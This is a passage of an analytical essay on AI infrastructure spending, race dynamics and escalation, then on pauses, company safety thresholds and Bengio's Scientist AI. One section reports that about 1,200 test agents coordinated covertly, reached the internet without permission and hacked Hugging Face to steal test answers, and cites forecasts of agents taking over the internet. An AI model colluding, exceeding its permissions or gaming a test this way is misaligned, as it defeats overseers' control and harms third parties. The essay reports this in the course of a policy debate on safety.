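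The simplest explanation for the continued spending is that companies expect a return on it, and the evidence on demand supports that expectation. Anthropic reports that more than 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 in the past year, over twelve times as many as a year earlier. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) treats Microsoft's strong cash flow as evidence that its investment is paying off. Amazon told investors that AWS could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Starting from its current annualized sales, AWS would need to grow about 40% a year to get there in five years, or 18% a year, less than half its current growth rate, to get there in ten.

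In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Ed Zitron (2026), a technology writer and one of the AI industry's fiercest critics, calls the models an interesting technology that can speed up small pieces of work, but objects that a trillion dollars of capital expenditure is far too much to pay for that. His judgement of what the models can do rests largely on his own occasional use, such as fixing an add-on for a computer game, and fits poorly with how much they have improved since 2025, but his point about cost does not depend on it.

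*AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (Collins, 2026) raises a similar doubt, claiming that earning back the $1.5 trillion spent on infrastructure might require AI to replace 250 million jobs. That is $6,000 a job, so far fewer jobs would be enough if AI companies could charge more for each, and they can also sell work that nobody did before. Because the $1.5 trillion is already spent, it should not affect the decision on whether to build next year's data centres.

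*Dambisa Moyo outlines four steps that firms should take* looks at companies that buy AI. Moyo, an economist, writes that corporate bills for language models have risen 320% since 2023 while the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% in three years, which implies that companies buy roughly 40 times as many tokens as before. She sees firms paying ever more for few measurable benefits. But the bills alone do not show waste, because buyers often spend more on something when its price collapses and it becomes worth using for smaller tasks. She also cites a 2025 MIT report that 95% of generative AI pilot projects missed their goals. That is a poor record, but it predates the better models of the past year, and a few large successes can pay for many cheap failures.

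Her advice is better than her evidence. She wants buyers to compare the cost of AI with the cost of people doing the same task, tie part of the supplier's pay to results, and set deadlines for seeing clear benefits. These steps would give buyers a kill criterion, and they would give the companies building data centres better information about future demand than they get from customers who are still experimenting.

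Competition is also pushing prices down. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Moyo notes that leading Chinese models cost less than a tenth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.8, and that companies such as Airbnb are turning to them.

The cloud companies also fund some of the demand for their own computing. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may add $20 billion, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic in turn has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Even if Anthropic spent all of that investment on these contracts, it would cover only about a third of them, so most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. The amount those customers pay is therefore a better sign of returns than the cloud companies'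 total sales.

### Can overbuilding be the safer choice?

Some executives argue that arriving late would cost more than building too much, as Zuckerberg did in 2025 when he defended Meta's spending. In October 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity". He told analysts that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in".

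The race argument can be sound for each company and still leave all of them worse off. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to build the data centre that costs 100. If only one builds, that company earns 150 after running costs. If both build, competition cuts this to 50 each. A company that waits while its rival builds loses existing business worth 80. The table shows the first company's result.

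| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | +50 | −50 |
| Company waits | 0 | −80 |

Building is better for the company whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both build and both lose 50, although both would have preferred that neither build. Neither is making a sunk-cost mistake, since neither had spent anything beforehand. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google acknowledged an AI bubble while remaining optimistic about AI, and this kind of competition may explain how they could do both.

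Alphabet has a search business to protect. Growth in its search and related revenue fell from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third as users turned to answers written by its own AI model, Gemini. If Google had not offered those answers, it might have lost those users to a rival.

But the race argument depends on how much a company would lose by being late. If waiting while the rival builds lost only 40 in the example, the company should wait, because building would lose 50. The cheap Chinese models suggest that a follower can sometimes offer a similar product at a much lower price. Jassy would reply that customers who use AI on AWS also buy more of its other services, which makes them harder to win back later. A company that relies on the race argument should be able to estimate the loss from being late, because without an estimate the argument justifies any amount of spending.

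### How to recognise escalation

Escalation can only follow bad news, and most of the news about demand has been good. The clearest bad news came on 29 October, when the four companies lost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. They still say they expect to spend more in 2027. Microsoft did cut this year's plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. Confidence, fear of a rival and escalation could each explain this persistence, so we cannot tell from it which is at work.

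The explanations would diverge in other circumstances.

| Event | If companies expect returns | If they fear being late | If past spending drives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand weakens but rivals keep building | They cut | They continue | They continue |
| Rivals cut back but demand stays strong | They continue | They cut | They continue |
| A new chief executive takes over | Little change | Little change | They cut |
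| A project costs more by accident, with the same prospects | Little change | Little change | They are slower to abandon it |

Accidental differences in cost provide the best test because Guenzel used the same method to study takeovers. A researcher could compare data centres whose builders paid different amounts for similar equipment because of a currency movement or a supplier's delay, and see which ones the owners later abandoned. The researcher would need to know each project's cost, how much of its capacity customers used, the price they paid, and the return managers forecast when they approved it. Companies publish totals for whole divisions, which are too coarse for this. Rental prices for older chips would also help show whether equipment is losing value faster than its owners assume.

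The test of a new chief executive may be hard to run at Anthropic and Meta. Nolan reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold most of the power through special classes of shares, and Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes in a similar way. If these companies start to escalate, they will therefore lack one of the usual remedies, replacing the chief executive.

### Railways and fibre-optic cable

Optimists sometimes reply that investors may lose money but society will keep what they built. In the 1840s, British investors rushed into railway shares. Share prices fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850, but the country kept the lines. Buyers often paid only a deposit at first and owed the rest as construction went on, so many had to keep paying after they had lost faith in the investment. Companies with long computing contracts might end up in a similar position.

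In the late 1990s telecommunications companies overbuilt in the same way. According to Duke University, the boom left more than 80 million miles of fibre-optic cable, which greatly lowered the cost of internet access, though much of it was never profitable for its original backers. In the crash that began in 2000, the NASDAQ share index fell by 76%, and about 300,000 technology workers lost their jobs within two years.

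Losses from an AI crash could spread beyond the companies to shareholders and, where companies have borrowed, to lenders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a survey in which 62% of Americans reported owning shares in 2025. If the owner in the example had borrowed 80 of the 100, the data centre would repay only 50, so the owner would lose 20 and the lenders 30. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) warns that the longer the investment surge and its financial engineering continue, the more damage their end is likely to do. That is probably right about the size of a crash, because each year adds more assets and debt, but it does not show that a crash is coming.

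Electricity customers could also lose money if a data centre closes before it has paid for the power lines built to serve it. In *I've done some sums*, the Irish economist John FitzGerald (2026) doubts that AI can deliver a return for investors. He wants data centres to pay the full cost of strengthening the grid at the start and to get lower charges over the next 20 years.

The comparison with the telecoms boom is too gloomy in two respects. Much of the fibre laid during the boom went unused for years, whereas Alphabet says demand for its data centres exceeds supply. The biggest AI builders are also very profitable in their other businesses, unlike many of the telecoms companies that went bankrupt, though this difference is narrowing as the AI builders borrow more.

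In another respect the comparison is too optimistic. Railway cuttings and buried fibre last for decades, and engineers could later send far more data through the same fibre by replacing the equipment at each end. Most AI spending, however, goes on equipment that wears out. Suppose a data centre's owner goes bankrupt after two years and a buyer takes it over for 20. The buyer can cut prices so that revenue falls from 15 a year to 12, and still make 21 over the remaining three years. Users get cheaper AI for those three years and afterwards keep the building, the power connection and whatever people have learned from the models, but somebody has to pay for new chips.

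## Could an AI path that works still be a wrong turn for society?

A financial crash would hurt investors, lenders and perhaps electricity customers. Many people who tried to slow AI down in 2026 were more worried about what would happen if the technology succeeded. They feared that it would give its owners everything it promised but harm everyone else much more than the owners gained.

### Why success could be the problem

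Their main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, because AI agents now do much of the work.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examined how much automating AI research could speed up progress. The answer depends on *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more AI researchers on the same chips, so if *r* is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r*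 between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the data are limited, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the acceleration.

Rapid progress is dangerous if defences take longer to build than the threats it creates. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

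Developers might also lose control of their systems. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test were each supposed to work alone. Instead, they coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. The damage was small, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. This is one person's forecast, but he sees unreleased models.

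### Slow down, change course or stop

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes a policy expert who had talked to many signers and said they wanted only the ability to pause later. In effect they wanted an abandonment option for the whole industry. They believed the world lacked the tools to exercise one, according to the text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

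Amodei went further in September and called for companies to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. On 30 November he outlined a law that, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), would include independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. On the same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, both intend to keep building AI.

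Some people think building superintelligence now would be a mistake even if it worked. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing it. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both the left and the right. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. The letter does not specify who would decide that these conditions had been met. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely.

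The proposals have had little success in Washington. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no new law, and the companies had only signed a voluntary accord at the White House. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. That is a good reason to exempt small models, but a much weaker objection to rules for the few companies at the frontier. Safety advocates would resist a broad exemption, because anyone can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

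### Company safety thresholds as kill criteria

AI companies had already promised to pause work in certain circumstances. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy to pause training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. OpenAI pledged to pause development until it could build better controls if a system reached a level of risk the company called "critical".

These promises resemble kill criteria, but each company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have reached OpenAI's critical level. OpenAI did not confirm this, but it deactivated the unreleased model involved, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced a pause in training. These are some of the steps OpenAI's rule might have required, but outsiders cannot tell whether the rule influenced the company's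 decisions.

The companies have also loosened their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that such promises made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace.

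Critics answer that the promise lapsed in exactly the conditions it was meant for. Anthropic can't control its rivals' behaviour, which can justify a revision, but competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and Anthropic wrote the revision itself while wanting to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He names no measurement, date or independent judge, so this is more a statement of intent than a rule.

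Anthropic's newest commitment is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security problems.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that waiting 14 days for each generation of AI models is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that people will lose control after six more generations. Waiting 14 days each time would then gain 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone would gain 12 to 18 months. Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any delay it can get,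 whatever its rivals do.

### What can one company achieve by stopping?

How long a company can delay the most advanced AI by pausing depends on how far ahead it is. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week pause delays the most advanced AI by six weeks, but a one-year pause delays it by only three months, because the rival catches up and takes the lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

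This arithmetic may understate the effect of a pause. Amodei accepts that being in the lead speeds up the whole field, so a leader that stops may slow its followers too. A pause may also persuade others to join, which is the main hope of those who want companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA).

The blogger Scott Alexander opposed that strategy in his essay *Against SURA*. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says he would most like every company and government to agree to pause, and next best would be for the companies that care most about safety to pause. If both fail, he wants to keep open a third plan, in which the careful companies get as far ahead as they can and use their lead to work on safety before releasing anything. Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to the same plan as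 that of people who want one country to dominate AI, since both groups race because they think they are the good side. Another critic, Mowshowitz (2026), thinks anyone who might be helping to build something lethal needs a very good reason to carry on, as he writes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a company would use its lead to work on safety. A company under pressure from investors would be tempted to use it to develop products instead, and the revised pause commitments suggest that promises offer limited protection against this.

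Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more limited pause, in which one company stops its capability research and moves the staff to safety and product work, but resumes if its rivals do not follow. This caps what the company can lose. Suppose it loses 10 from a two-month trial pause and would gain 100 from a general pause. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that rivals will join is greater than one in ten. Irving also rejects the idea that it would be easier to get a company to promise "we will pause if you do", because the company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

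*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, tries to make that evidence clearer. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when one model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Respondents did not have to say how dangerous is sufficient, so they may have agreed less than the figure suggests. Competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down, and Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would need government support.

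### Could a different kind of AI be safer?

Some researchers want to redirect AI research instead of slowing it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, thinks the danger comes mostly from AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

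A Scientist AI could also act as a guard for ordinary agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and the action is harmless under one but has a 20% chance of causing serious harm under the other. A system that picked a single theory might rate the action as safe. The Scientist AI would average the two risks to get 10%, and block the action if the limit was 1%.

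The design depends on the system giving honest and accurate probabilities for events that have never happened, and nobody has shown that a system as capable as the best agents can do this. It might also be easy to turn a very capable Scientist AI into an agent, by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and then does it. Customers pay for agents because they get work done, so companies have little commercial reason to build Scientist AI instead. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop it, started in 2025 with about $30 million, 3% of what LeCun was raising for world models. If Scientist AI does turn out to be safer but is neglected, the present path would be a wrong turn in two senses, because it would have harmed society and crowded out something better.

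### Technologies that people have held back

People often dismiss proposals to stop AI because they think nobody can resist a profitable technology. The research group AI Impacts looked for counterexamples, which it calls "resisted technological temptations". Its founder, Katja Grace, listed many of them in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers largely complied, and resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. Scientists have also held back from cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, although this might cost little compared with the damage from warming. A Harvard team gave up even a small outdoor experiment in 2024, after years of opposition.

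Restraint can also be a mistake. In 1979 American regulators banned vaccines made from group A streptococcus, after some children in a small trial developed rheumatic fever. The ban lasted until 2006, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. The group also cites American nuclear power. Stricter rules and public opposition made new plants slow and expensive to build, and for decades utilities started almost none.

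Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that there is little danger of stopping AI for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. The DNA pause supports this, but the vaccine ban lasted 27 years. AI would have far more customers and investors pressing for its return than that vaccine did, so a stop of that length seems unlikely.

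The examples also differ from AI in how much someone could gain by cheating. A biologist who broke the 1974 pause might have published a few months before rivals, while a country that secretly continued with AI might expect a decisive military advantage. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Large data centres are harder to hide than laboratories, and Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to verify an agreement before anyone needs one. Verification would be easier now than after algorithms improve enough for developers to train dangerous models on much less equipment.

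### Reasons to keep going

Delaying AI could delay cures, which Amodei feels personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about one in 1,300. By this reasoning, delay makes sense if the risk is several per cent and an extra year would reduce it noticeably, but not if the risk is negligible or the year would be wasted.

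Amodei gives a reason to think the year would be useful. He believes a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to misbehave in interesting ways, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Researchers can now see some of the dangers before the technology is too entrenched to change, which partly avoids Collingridge's dilemma. Having so much to study already also weakens another common argument for speed, that safety researchers need ever stronger models.

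The most difficult objection to a pause concerns China. If Chinese companies are a few months behind, American companies could all pause for only those few months before losing their lead, unless China paused too. Amodei therefore wants to slow down at home and restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, but thinks Anthropic's own standard of safety is "woefully inadequate".

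These arguments all concern the future, so even a new company could make them. The claim that too much money has gone into AI to stop now appeals to past spending. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists the size of the investment among the obstacles to a slowdown, and reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes about AI. The claim that the investment is too large to stop can mean several things.

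| Reason for continuing | Is it a sunk-cost argument? | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The money already spent would be wasted | Yes | It is not a reason to continue |
| Shareholders and lenders would lose money | No, if it counts only future losses | A pause that lets companies keep selling existing models |
| Companies would have to pay for computing they had ordered | No, this is an exit cost | Using that computing to run existing models or for safety research |
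| Patients would wait longer for cures | No | Evidence that existing models can do most of the medical research |
| China would get there first | No | An agreement that both sides can verify |

Adding the money spent to the fall in share prices would count the same loss twice, because investors paid for the data centres in the hope of the profits that the share prices reflect. Pausing the training of new models would also cost much less than closing the industry, since companies could still rent out the data centres and sell the models they already have.

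The people who run AI companies have personal reasons to continue, including their wealth and their place in history. The same kind of private benefit kept drug company managers attached to weak drugs, and it would exist even if nothing had been spent. This is a good argument for letting someone else judge when to stop. Amodei's proposed law would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period, but Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly designed powers to slow every company except the one it preferred.
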